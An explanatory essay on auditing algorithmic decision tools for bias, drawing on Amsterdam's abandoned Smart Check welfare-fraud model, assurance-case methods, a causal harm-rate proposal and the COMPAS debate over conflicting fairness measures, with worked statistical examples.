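When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker decides whether to refer the application to investigators. The investigators can demand bank records, summon the applicant and visit the applicant's home unannounced. The applicant may also have to wait longer for money. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

In 2019 the city began designing a model, Smart Check, to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people while finding a greater proportion of applications with errors, and expected to save €2.4 million a year. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the project after the city gave them several versions of the model and data on its results.

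Smart Check scored applicants on 15 characteristics, including their assets, earlier benefits and number of recorded addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and postcode, and chose a model whose workings people can inspect. They trained it on 3,400 past investigations, which meant it could learn any bias in how staff had chosen and judged those cases.

In autumn 2021 the city presented the plan to its Participation Council, a body of up to 15 welfare clients, advocates and other representatives. In March 2022, after two more meetings, the council advised the city to stop. It argued that using the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also objected that treating age as a sign of fraud was discriminatory, according to the city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam. The city removed age and some other variables but continued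 the project.

In May 2022 Amsterdam tested its welfare fraud model for bias. The city had chosen to equalise the "false positive share" across groups, meaning the number of people in a group whom the model wrongly flags, divided by everyone in the group. It chose this measure because needless investigations do harm, and the measure shows how that burden falls on each group. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results for the first model.

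| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those who did not need investigating (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model wrongly flagged a larger share of non-Dutch applicants, but its flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women, the opposite of the model's pattern.

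To correct the model, the city changed how much each training case counted. Cases that deserved investigation counted for less if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and for more if they had a Western one. Cases that did not deserve investigation were weighted the opposite way. In tests, this nearly equalised the false positive share of Western and non-Western applicants. But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew, and so did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants.

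The city also completed data protection, human rights and AI impact assessments, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*. Elected councillors learned of the project only in March 2023, shortly before the pilot.

The pilot screened nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. Smart Check flagged more people than the old process and was no better than a caseworker at finding applications that needed investigation. Its bias had also reversed, making it 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. The journalists found that it also wrongly flagged applicants with children more often, a bias the city had not checked for.

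Lighthouse Reports suggests that the model's cut-off was too low. More than half of the training cases deserved investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. A higher cut-off would have produced fewer flags, but the reversed bias is harder to explain.

The city's account of the pilot is more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to outperform the old method, false positives fell, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, partly because Smart Check replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two methods directly. The city's caution about bias is reasonable for a pilot of this size. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women, or 18.3%, would give a z-score of about 1.8,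 just below the usual significance threshold of 1.96.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not rule out discrimination. The city council agreed the following April. Screening went back to the caseworkers, even though the city's tests had found bias there too. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". The city estimated that Smart Check had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

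A bias test would not have raised two points that people made about the city's model. Members of the Participation Council had wanted the city to work on other problems, such as the cost of living and the rule that clients must document every change in their circumstances. Hans de Zwart, an informal adviser who opposed the model, asked why the city didn't build a model to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply.

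### Who writes the assessment, and who can act on it

Critics say that organisations write these assessments about themselves, often keep them private and seldom drop a project because of them. Selbst (2021), in *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, considers some of this unavoidable. According to the Institute for the Future of Work's summary of the paper, only a system's creators have the necessary information, so they will always have some discretion, and the process needs their cooperation. Selbst wants regulators to learn how firms build software, so that they can ask for documents at "pause points" in development when firms can provide them.

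Metcalf and colleagues argue that an assessment creates accountability only if it goes to a "forum", a body that can question it and demand changes. US environmental law gives government agencies this power over private developers, but agencies usually judge their own privacy assessments. A company that commissions a human rights assessment also decides for itself which problems to fix, although defenders reply that it still has to worry about public criticism and boycotts.

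Smart Check provides evidence for both sides. The Participation Council's objection led the city to remove age from the design, but the city was free to ignore the council's main advice, and three completed assessments did not prevent the pilot. The city had also predicted in its Algorithm Register entry that the model would treat groups more equally than caseworkers did on almost every sensitive trait, but the pilot's results did not support this prediction. The project ended because the city kept testing after launch and an official with the power to stop it was willing to do so.

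Publishing assessments partly answers the complaint about secrecy. Canadian departments have to publish their final assessments, and Amsterdam's openness allowed journalists to check its figures and find the problem with parents. According to the Institute for the Future of Work's *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, an early proposal from the AI Now Institute, a research group, aimed to help affected communities judge where, or whether, using a system is acceptable. But their judgment would have no force unless they had a say in the decision.

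In Amsterdam, welfare clients still have only an advisory role. The City of Amsterdam (2024) abolished the Participation Council in January 2024, saying the system was not working properly. It has since set up an advisory council on the welfare law. The City of Amsterdam's *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet* (2025) reserves at least six of the new council's maximum of twelve seats for clients or their representatives.

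## The case for building audit results into an assurance argument

An employer that ran every kind of audit on its screening tool might find an impact ratio of 0.76, equal error rates and a small gap in a paired test, along with a causal estimate and a forecast of harm. Together, these results wouldn't settle whether the tool is fair. The ratio makes it look unfair and the error rates make it look fair, so an employer that wants to keep the tool can publish the error rates and leave out the ratio.

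People who favour assurance arguments reply that a result is evidence only for or against a particular claim, about a particular use, under certain assumptions. The ratio of 0.76 is strong evidence that the tool selects the two groups at different rates, but weak evidence that it treats equally qualified people differently. It provides almost no evidence about how the tool would perform for a different job with different applicants. The employer should therefore write down what it wants others to believe about the tool and show how each result supports or undermines that claim.

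Kaas, Burr and colleagues (*Fair by design*, 2024) point out that the company behind COMPAS, the tool courts use to predict reoffending, has not publicly explained why it chose to satisfy some measures of fairness and not others. A written assurance argument would have let critics examine the company's reasons.

### From reactor fires to written arguments

An assurance case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated use. The first kind was the safety case, which the British nuclear industry adopted in 1965 in response to the 1957 Windscale reactor fire, according to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). The offshore oil industry followed after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, and the high-rise building sector after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. Detailed safety rules can fall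 behind a fast-changing technology. Under a safety case regime, the regulator sets the goal and the operator must argue that its own methods meet it.

In the 1990s, researchers at the University of York developed a way to draw these arguments as diagrams, the Goal Structuring Notation. It draws on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of everyday argument, in which evidence makes a claim more believable without proving it. The main parts are:

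- a goal, which is a claim that could be true or false;
- a strategy, which explains how the author splits a goal into smaller ones;
- context, which defines the terms and says which system and use the goal covers;
- an assumption, which the author relies on without proving;
- evidence, such as a test result, which supports a goal directly (the notation's own word is "solution").

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) illustrates the notation with an insulin pump. The top goal is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. The context identifies the pump, refers to the user's guide for the meaning of "routine", and defines "adequately safe" as reducing every risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The strategy is to address each known hazard in turn, so the smaller goals cover low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. Hawkins keeps splitting goals until a piece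 of evidence can support each one.

The notation also has symbols for challenges. A rebuttal is a reason to think that a goal is false. An undercutting challenge is a reason to think that the evidence does not support the goal, though the goal may still be true. In the pump example, someone finds a report of allergic reactions to the pump's materials, a hazard missing from the list. The developers have to add it and deal with it before they can claim to have covered every known hazard.

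### Arguing that a system is ethical

Burr and Leslie (2021), in *Ethical Assurance*, extended the method from safety to goals such as fairness and explainability. They describe a cycle in which a team reflects on its goals and what meeting them would require, acts to meet those requirements, and gathers evidence to justify its claims.

The cycle starts before anyone builds the system. Burr and Leslie imagine a hospital tool that predicts which patients will deteriorate. If many local patients have poor working conditions and the model has no variable for this, it may misjudge their risk. A team that notices the gap early can still change which data it collects, or abandon the project if it finds that the risks outweigh the benefits.

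Free software is now available for the method. The Alan Turing Institute's *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance of Digital Health and Healthcare* demonstrates the software in two case studies on fairness and health equity. The institute's training guide, *Developing Trustworthy Assurance*, offers starting templates for arguments about fairness and explainability.

Kaas and colleagues applied the method to a tool that predicts high blood pressure in people with type 2 diabetes. Their top claim is that the tool is fair. Lower claims are that it does not discriminate against patients and, more narrowly, against marginalised subgroups. The type of evidence depends on the claim. Test results can support a claim about error rates, while meeting records can support a claim that a suitably diverse team designed the tool. The researchers also consider that clinicians may lose skills if they rely on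 the tool too much.

The tool's developers used 42,000 of 476,000 patient records and the 20 measurements that appeared most often. A reviewer could challenge that choice, because people who rarely see a doctor may have too few measurements to be included.

Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022), in *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, provide a fuller template called PRAISE. Its top claim is that using the system is ethically acceptable, meaning that nobody affected could reasonably reject the decision to use it. Three parts of the argument cover the system's benefits, its risks of unjustified harm and its limits on people's autonomy. A fourth, on justice, examines how all three are distributed among different groups. Information about the system and the decisions behind it must support every part.

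Under this demanding standard, no group may bear risks without benefiting, and people who bear risks for very little benefit should be compensated. The system also must not entrench existing inequalities. If the developers cannot meet these conditions, Porter and colleagues' working assumption is that nobody should deploy the system. An employer, for example, would have to explain what rejected applicants gain from its screening tool.

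The BIG argument, a later extension by Habli and colleagues, combines PRAISE with separate arguments about the safety of the AI model and of the wider system around it, including the people who use it. The wider system matters for a screening tool because a recruiter can correct the model's mistakes or add new ones.

### A case for the screening tool

Suppose the employer's top claim is that the tool does not unjustifiably disadvantage group B when it screens applicants for warehouse jobs at the employer's rural site. The context defines disadvantage as a lower selection rate or greater harm from the tool's mistakes. A disadvantage is justified if the criterion behind it predicts good work and no equally useful criterion would cause a smaller gap.

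The employer's strategy is to consider each way the tool could disadvantage group B, which produces four smaller claims:

1. The tool treats equally qualified applicants alike, whatever their group.
2. Any remaining gap in selection comes from work experience, and the job requires experience.
3. The tool's mistakes do no more harm to group B than to group A.
4. The first three claims will remain true while the tool is in use.

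The evidence comes from the earlier examples, on the assumption that the paired test of 1,000 applications used this tool.

| Evidence | Result | What it supports or undermines | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group comparison | Impact ratio of 0.76 | Undermines the top claim | Why the selection rates differ |
| Group comparison | The tool wrongly rejects 20% of suitable applicants in each group | Partly supports claim 3 | Whether managers judge good work fairly in both groups |
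| Paired test | 50 decisions changed in A's favour and 30 in B's | Undermines claim 1 | Whether the tool also reacts to signals other than names |
| Causal estimate | Experience accounts for 10 or 11 of the 12 points | Supports the first half of claim 2 | Whether the causal graph is right |
| Impact assessment | Wrongful rejection costs 30 people from B and 10 from A their only chance of local work for a year | Undermines claim 3 | Whether past applicants' access to cars is typical |

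Comparing the paired test with the causal estimate helps check both. If half the test applications came from each group, 70% of them would show experience. At the selection rates from the causal analysis, the tool would then select 45% of applications under A names and 43.5% under B names. The paired test found 45% and 43%. This agreement makes it less likely that either result comes from a mistake in its method.

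The impact ratio of 0.76 is a rebuttal that counts against the top claim until the employer answers it. Equal error rates don't answer it, because bias in the managers' ratings could produce them. The causal estimate answers it only in part, because the employer has no evidence that experienced people do this job better. The employer needs to study its own warehouse workers, and if experience makes no difference to how well they do the job, both claim 2 and the top claim fail.

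The employer has no good answer on claim 1, so it has to change the tool. If the tool selected inexperienced applicants from B as often as those from A, B's selection rate would rise from 38% to 40%, and the impact ratio would rise to exactly 0.80.

The tool would satisfy the four-fifths rule, but it would still select group B less often by 10 percentage points, far more than chance would explain (z is about 4.5). The employer would also still have to show that the job requires experience.

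### What the employer has to do next

Hawkins gives five ways to respond to a challenge: show that it is mistaken, change the system or the argument, explain why the evidence deserves confidence, specify how people must operate the system, or monitor for the problem. For the screening tool, the responses become conditions that the employer has to meet before release:

- change how the tool treats inexperienced applicants, then repeat the paired test on the new version;
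- show that experience predicts good work in this warehouse, or stop using it;
- adopt both remedies from the impact assessment, the recruiter's check of rejected applications and an end to the one-year wait.

Even after the recruiter's check, suitable applicants from B would be five times as likely as those from A to lose their only chance of local work, so the employer can't keep claim 3 as it stands. It has to add another remedy, such as transport to other employers, or admit the difference and argue that it is tolerable.

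Claim 4 needs monitoring. Burr and Leslie want teams to set limits early in a project, because a model can become less accurate as conditions change. In Porter and colleagues' example of a driverless taxi service, the city council might agree to publish air quality data and reconsider the service if air quality falls below a set level.

Suppose 500 people from each group apply through the screening tool every three months, and the true impact ratio is 0.80. If the employer reopened the case whenever the measured ratio fell below 0.80, it would do so about half the time by chance. A limit of 0.70 would cause a false alarm in about 3% of quarters, but if the true ratio fell to 0.70, the employer would have about a 50% chance of missing the drop in any one quarter. It could use the lower limit each quarter and a higher one for the whole year's data.

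Outside reviewers need records to check any of this. The employer should keep each version of the tool and the argument, the results behind them, the names of the people who approved the release, and every challenge and its answer.

### Using causal estimates as evidence for regulators

If an employer draws its causal graph after seeing the results, it can choose a graph that makes the tool look good. In September 2026, Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026), in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, proposed that organisations publish the graph before they use a system. The graph labels each path from the protected trait to the decision as allowed or disallowed. An auditor then calculates the Causal Harm Rate (CHR):

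CHR = (1/N) × Σᵢ 1[Dᵢ(a) ≠ Dᵢ(b)]

Here Dᵢ(a) and Dᵢ(b) are the decisions person i would receive as a member of group a and of group b, if the change of group affected the decision only along the disallowed paths. The term in square brackets is 1 if the two decisions differ and 0 if they match, so the CHR is the share of people whose decision would change. The proposed limit is 0.05. Each decision also gets a signed digital record that identifies the graph in force at the time, so an auditor can detect later tampering.

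Kareem and Çeliktaş tested the measure on 10,000 simulated loan applicants, whose characteristics they matched to statistics from the Palestine Monetary Authority. They created four versions of the data and trained a model on each.

| Version | CHR | Men approved | Women approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added bias | 0.012 | 32.1% | 25.5% |
| Gender affects approval only through allowed factors | 0.000 | 32.1% | 25.5% |
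| Direct penalty for women | 0.430 | 45.0% | 16.3% |
| Penalty for people over 55, as a stand-in for gender | 0.386 | 30.6% | 20.9% |

In the second version, approval rates differ by 6.6 points, but the CHR is zero because the whole gap comes through factors that the lender had declared acceptable. The CHR does not test whether they are. Two experts chose the arrows in the graph and labelled them, and they agreed less about which arrows were acceptable (0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about which belonged in the graph (0.81).

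In the version with a direct penalty for women, leaving the direct arrow from gender to the decision out of the graph reduced the CHR from 0.430 to 0.012, and the audit missed the discrimination. Adding an unnecessary arrow hardly changed the result. A regulator that adopted this method should therefore require the direct arrow in every graph, even if the organisation is sure that it has no effect. The signed records would not reveal a missing arrow, because they show only that nobody has swapped the graph since the record was signed.

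The finding of a direct penalty held up when the researchers simulated hidden confounders. Even with the strongest one, the lower end of the 95% interval was about 0.21, well above the limit. However, the fourth version's CHR of 0.386 for gender makes little sense. In the published equations, age does not depend on gender, so changing someone's gender could not affect the decision through age.

The researchers also used 1,000 real credit records from Germany, and assumed that sex had a direct effect that the rules would forbid. The CHR was 0.204, while the gap in approval rates was 8.7 points. They conclude that group comparisons understate harm, but the two figures measure different things. The CHR counts changed decisions in both directions, whereas changes in opposite directions cancel out in a gap. In the screening tool's paired test, for example, 80 of 1,000 decisions changed, a rate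 of 0.08. This is above the proposed limit, even though the gap was only 2 points.

### The lesson of the Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalls finding in his 2009 official review that the manufacturers had written it without the people who flew and maintained the aircraft, few of whom knew it existed. He also found that the safety case left 40% of the risks without a proper solution, including the one that destroyed the plane.

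Haddon-Cave, a judge, concluded that people tended to write military safety cases to show that an aircraft was safe rather than to find what might make it unsafe, which made the cases "self-fulfilling prophesies". He also distrusted the diagrams, some yards long, because their complexity gave people false comfort. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson has argued that safety cases encourage people to look for evidence that supports what they already believe, which is known as confirmation bias.

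The same thing could easily happen with fairness. An employer that has already paid for a screening tool will want to conclude that it is fair. It could define "disadvantage" in the argument's context as unequal error rates. The tool's equal error rates would then support the top claim, and the impact ratio of 0.76 would never appear.

Haddon-Cave still thought safety cases were "invaluable" when people used them properly. He recommended calling them "risk cases", keeping them short, and giving the people who operate and maintain the equipment a major part in writing them. The Military Aviation Authority's *MASSC Issue 3*, a British manual on safety cases for aircraft, keeps the method and devotes a chapter to its pitfalls.

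To counter confirmation bias, Hawkins has authors look for challenges at each level of the argument before moving to the next. The challenges stay in the document even after the authors answer them. For the screening tool, the impact ratio would appear in the diagram from the start, and readers could judge the authors' answer to it. But authors still decide which challenges are significant enough to include, so Hawkins also calls for independent review.

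Independent reviewers help only if they examine the argument itself. Haddon-Cave found that auditors of safety cases tended to check the process rather than the substance. A reviewer of the employer's case should be able to see all the results, question the definitions and add challenges that the employer cannot delete. Applicants from group B should have the same right to add challenges, since they may know about effects that neither the employer nor the reviewer has considered.

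These reforms have not ended the problem. The nuclear industry has used safety cases longer than any other, yet the UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) recommends that they return to their original purpose as documents for operators to use, "not a paper exercise for regulatory approval".

### Do assurance cases improve decisions?

Nobody has shown convincingly that safety cases work. In *Safety Cases* (2020), Habli, Alexander and Hawkins called the evidence for their value "poor", even though all three work at York, where researchers developed much of the method. The main study of whether safety cases work relied on earlier publications and on interviews about people's own experience. Reports of successful projects were little more than anecdotes. Trials are difficult because companies rarely publish their safety cases, and managers are unlikely to pay for the same safety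 work twice so that researchers can compare two methods. Most other safety methods lack good evidence too.

Five years later, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* still says that organisations adopt safety cases because the idea seems sensible, without conclusive evidence that they are useful. There is even less evidence for ethical assurance. Burr and Leslie's hospital tool and Porter and colleagues' taxi service are both hypothetical, so they cannot show whether a written argument would have changed anyone's decision.

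An experiment on assurance arguments would be easier to run for a bias audit than for an aircraft. Researchers could give two panels the same results from a flawed screening tool, using an assurance argument for one panel and an ordinary report for the other, and count how many people on each panel approve the tool.

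## When fairness measures conflict, what decides between them?

An employer writing an assurance argument has to say which fairness measure it relies on, but the method includes no rule for choosing one. The best-known dispute over that choice concerns COMPAS, a tool US courts use to predict reoffending.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, and checked which defendants the police arrested again within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats any score above 4 out of 10 as a prediction that the person would reoffend. The table calls these people "flagged".

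| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and rearrested | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, but not rearrested | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, but rearrested | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, and not rearrested | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate (share rearrested) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate (share of rearrested people not flagged) | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

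ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased because it wrongly flagged Black defendants at nearly twice the rate of white defendants. When the reporters used a stricter cut-off, counting only scores of 8 or more, the ratio rose to three to one. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that, among people who did not reoffend, the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The odds were still 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, previous offences and the current charge, so criminal records did not explain the whole gap.

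Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, "unequivocally" rejected the finding of bias, according to Equivant's *Response to ProPublica*. It argued that a flag meant about the same thing for both groups, since the police rearrested 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants. That difference falls just short of statistical significance. Northpointe's case was weaker for low scores, because the police rearrested 35% of unflagged Black defendants and 29% of unflagged white defendants, a statistically significant difference.

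Both sides were right about their main figures. ProPublica compared the 805 wrongly flagged Black defendants with the 1,795 Black defendants who were not rearrested, which gives 45%. Northpointe compared the same 805 with the 2,174 Black defendants who were flagged, which gives 37%.

*ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the two-year sample mistakenly included too many reoffenders, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. This distorted the predictive values but hardly affected the false positive and false negative rates, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome.

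### Why no tool can satisfy every measure

Chouldechova showed that the conflict follows from arithmetic. Suppose a tool with true positive rate TPR and positive predictive value PPV is applied to a group of N people with base rate p.

- The tool correctly flags N × p × TPR people.
- For every correct flag it makes (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so it wrongly flags N × p × TPR × (1 − PPV)/PPV people.
- The group contains N × (1 − p) people who will not reoffend. Dividing the wrong flags by this number gives the false positive rate, FPR:

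FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly. In Broward County, p/(1 − p), where p is the base rate, was 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. If PPV and TPR had been identical, the false positive rate would still have been 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

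Chouldechova calculated that, to give Black defendants the same predictive value and false positive rate as white defendants, COMPAS would have had to miss about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended, instead of 28%.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about scores. A scoring method can meet three conditions at once only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The first condition is that the score is calibrated in each group, in the strict sense that, for example, 70% of people who score 0.7 have the outcome. The second is that people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups. The third is that people who don't have the outcome also get the same average score in both groups. The theorem applies to human judges as well as software.

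A short proof uses only averages. Let m₁ be the average score of people who have the outcome and m₀ the average score of people who don't. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate:

p = p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀

which rearranges to p × (1 − m₁) = (1 − p) × m₀.

If m₁ is below 1, then p/(1 − p) = m₀/(1 − m₁). The right side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal. If m₁ is 1, then m₀ must be 0, and prediction is perfect.

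The employer's screening tool faces the same limits. Its true positive rate is 0.80 in both groups, but its predictive value is 0.80 for group A and 0.63 for group B. Raising B's predictive value to 0.80 without changing its true positive rate requires a false positive rate of:

0.3/0.7 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 0.086

The tool would then select 60 unsuitable applicants from B instead of 140, along with the same 240 suitable ones. B's selection rate would fall from 38% to 30%, and the impact ratio from 0.76 to 0.60. The employer could rely equally on the tool's selections from both groups, but unsuitable applicants from A would be more than twice as likely to be selected as those from B. Equalising selection rates at 50% would instead require the tool to select 500 people from B, where only 300 are suitable, so its predictive value for B could not exceed 60%.

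### The case for one score and one cut-off

Some researchers think most of these measures are the wrong target. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) argue that designers should look at the consequences of decisions instead of enforcing a formal definition of fairness. Where people broadly agree on the harms and benefits, this usually means estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and applying the same cut-off to everyone.

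Their main example is screening for diabetes. A test is worth having if the patient's risk, multiplied by the benefit of early treatment, exceeds the cost of the test. If early treatment is worth 50 times what the test costs, doctors should screen everyone with a risk above 2%. The same cut-off is best for every patient, whatever their race.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated diabetes risk for about 15,000 US adults and applied a recommended screening cut-off of 1.5%. This cut-off selects 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans. Among people without diabetes, it selects 79% and 67%, so the groups differ in both selection rate and false positive rate. Doctors could screen 75% of each group by using a cut-off of 2.2% for Asian Americans and 1% for white Americans. But this would make both groups worse off, because some Asian Americans at relatively high risk would miss a useful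 test and some white Americans at low risk would have a needless one.

The philosopher Brian Hedden made a more general argument in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). Hedden imagines people in two rooms, each holding a coin marked with its true chance of landing heads. A predictor reads the mark and forecasts heads if the chance is above 50%. It uses all the relevant information and ignores which room the person is in, so it is hard to see how it could be unfair to anyone. Suppose each room holds 100 people, and every coin has either an 80% or a 20% chance of heads. On average, the results are:

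| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| People with 80% coins | 50 | 20 |
| People with 20% coins | 50 | 80 |
| Share forecast to get heads | 50% | 20% |
| True positive rate | 40/50 = 80% | 16/32 = 50% |
| False positive rate | 10/50 = 20% | 4/68 = 6% |

The error rates differ only because the rooms contain different mixtures of coins. The people in Room A who get tails include more with 80% coins, and the predictor wrongly predicted heads for all of them. Error rates depend on people far from the cut-off, while unequal treatment shows up at the cut-off. Economists call this problem inframarginality. With more varied coins, the predictive values can differ too. Hedden concludes that a perfectly fair predictor can violate all the common statistical measures except calibration within groups.

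A group's false positive rate can fall while its treatment gets worse. In an earlier version of the diabetes paper, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) imagine that prosecutors start prosecuting people, most of them Black, for minor drug offences, and that courts release these low-risk defendants before trial. If this added 1,000 Black defendants to ProPublica's data, none of whom COMPAS flagged and none of whom reoffended, the false positive rate for Black defendants would fall from 45% to 29%, even though the police had arrested 1,000 more Black people.

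Corbett-Davies and Goel also estimated each Broward defendant's risk of arrest for a violent offence, and supposed that judges would detain anyone above 25%. The best way to equalise false positive rates was to use cut-offs of 17% for white defendants and 31% for Black defendants. The paper gives these figures the other way round, but this must be a slip, because it explains that white defendants would face the stricter standard. A judge would then detain a white defendant with a 20% risk and release a Black defendant with a 30% risk. If the released person committed a violent crime, the victim would probably come from that person's own community.

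The philosophical paper *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) suggests that equal false positive rates seem important partly because they are easily confused with calibration. COMPAS flagged 45% of Black defendants who did not reoffend, which is easy to misread as the share of its flags on Black defendants that were wrong. That share was 37%.

Supporters of a single cut-off do not think that calibration is enough. A bank could score people only by neighbourhood, and the scores would be calibrated if Black and white residents of each neighbourhood defaulted equally often. Suppose half the residents of a mostly Black neighbourhood have a 2% risk of default and the other half have a 38% risk, so the bank scores everyone there at 20%. If it lends only to people with scores below 10%, it will reject them all. The residents with a 2% risk could fairly complain that the bank ignored information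 that would have shown they were safe borrowers.

Scores may also have to take account of a protected trait, such as sex, to be accurate. Among people in Broward County with a COMPAS score of 7, about 55% of women and 65% of men reoffended. Using the same cut-off for both sexes therefore holds women to a stricter standard. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but the county did not use it.

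### The case for equal error rates

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues that equal predictive accuracy is a poor measure of fairness because it concerns what a judge should believe about a defendant, while defendants usually object to what the judge does. She prefers to compare the ratio of false positives to false negatives. COMPAS wrongly flagged 805 Black defendants and wrongly cleared 532, a ratio of 1.5. For white defendants the ratio was 349 to 461, or 0.76. The tool's mistakes therefore tended to harm Black defendants more often than they helped them, while the reverse was true for white defendants.

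Hellman claims only that unequal ratios give a reason to suspect unfairness, not that they are unfair in themselves. This caution is necessary because Hedden's predictor in the example above also has unequal ratios, 10 to 10 in room A and 4 to 16 in room B.

ProPublica made a similar point when it replied to Northpointe that judges want to know how far they can trust a flag, but people whom the tool wrongly labels as future criminals have a different concern. Kleinberg and colleagues base this complaint on the principle that people who will behave in the same way should get comparable treatment. Those in the higher-scoring group, they write, "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores".

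Chouldechova worked out what this means for punishment. If flagged people get a longer sentence, the average difference between groups among people who will not reoffend is:

extra sentence for a flag × difference in false positive rates

If a flag adds 12 months to a sentence, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve on average about 2.6 months (12 × 0.214) more than white defendants who would not reoffend. Among defendants who would reoffend, the difference in false negative rates would produce a gap of about 2.4 months. Chouldechova also applied two hypothetical sentencing rules to the Broward data, using sentence ranges from Pennsylvania. Black defendants would have received longer average sentences for every class of offence except the most serious, which had too few cases to tell.

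This argument is stronger than a comparison of error rates alone, because it connects the gap to what happens to people. It also depends on what a flag leads to. If flagged defendants got help instead of longer sentences, the same error rates would mean that white reoffenders were more likely to miss out on help.

The most serious objection to the single cut-off is that the data may measure the wrong outcome. Courts want to predict crime, but COMPAS data record arrests. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that the police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Suppose 400 of 1,000 people in each group reoffend, but the police catch 300 of them in the Black group and only 200 in the white group. The recorded base rates would be 30% and 20%, although the true rate is 40% in both groups. A score could be perfectly calibrated to arrests and still wrongly rate Black defendants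 as higher risk. Hedden's example avoids this problem because the true chance is written on the coin.

However, testing for equal error rates relies on the same arrest records. In this example, 100 of the 700 Black people with no new arrest did reoffend, and so did 200 of the 800 white people. Some apparent false positives are therefore correct predictions, and more of these correct predictions are in the white group. An auditor who distrusts the arrest records should distrust both measures. Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest predicting arrests for violent crime, which researchers think are less affected by differences in policing. Recorded base rates still differed on that measure, at 21% for Black defendants and 12% for white defendants.

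### How close a tool can get

The theorems rule out exact equality, but few auditors would demand it. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) allowed measures to differ by a margin of 5 percentage points. They found many combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and predictive value that stayed within that margin when base rates differed by up to 10 points, and sometimes 20.

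They then looked for such combinations in five real datasets, with 16 prediction tasks and 32 pairings of a task with a trait such as sex or race. For all but three pairings, they could select a set of people that satisfied all three measures within the margin. Base rates near 50% made this easier. In US data on travel time to work, base rates differed by 21 points between racial groups, but solutions existed for selecting from 5% to 55% of people. In Ukrainian results for a German exam, base rates were 27% for rural students and 9% for urban ones, and no solution existed.

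Bell and colleagues chose the sets using the true outcomes, which are unknown when a tool makes a decision. Their results show that a fair enough selection exists, but not that anyone can train a model to find it.

If the screening tool's results for group A stayed the same, letting the groups' error rates differ by up to 5 points could raise B's predictive value only to 71%, still 9 points below A's. A more accurate tool could bring all three measures within the 5-point margin. With a true positive rate of 80% in both groups and false positive rates of 10% for A and 5% for B, the predictive values would be 89% for A and 87% for B. But unsuitable applicants from A would still be twice as likely to get through as those from B, and the impact ratio would be only 0.61.

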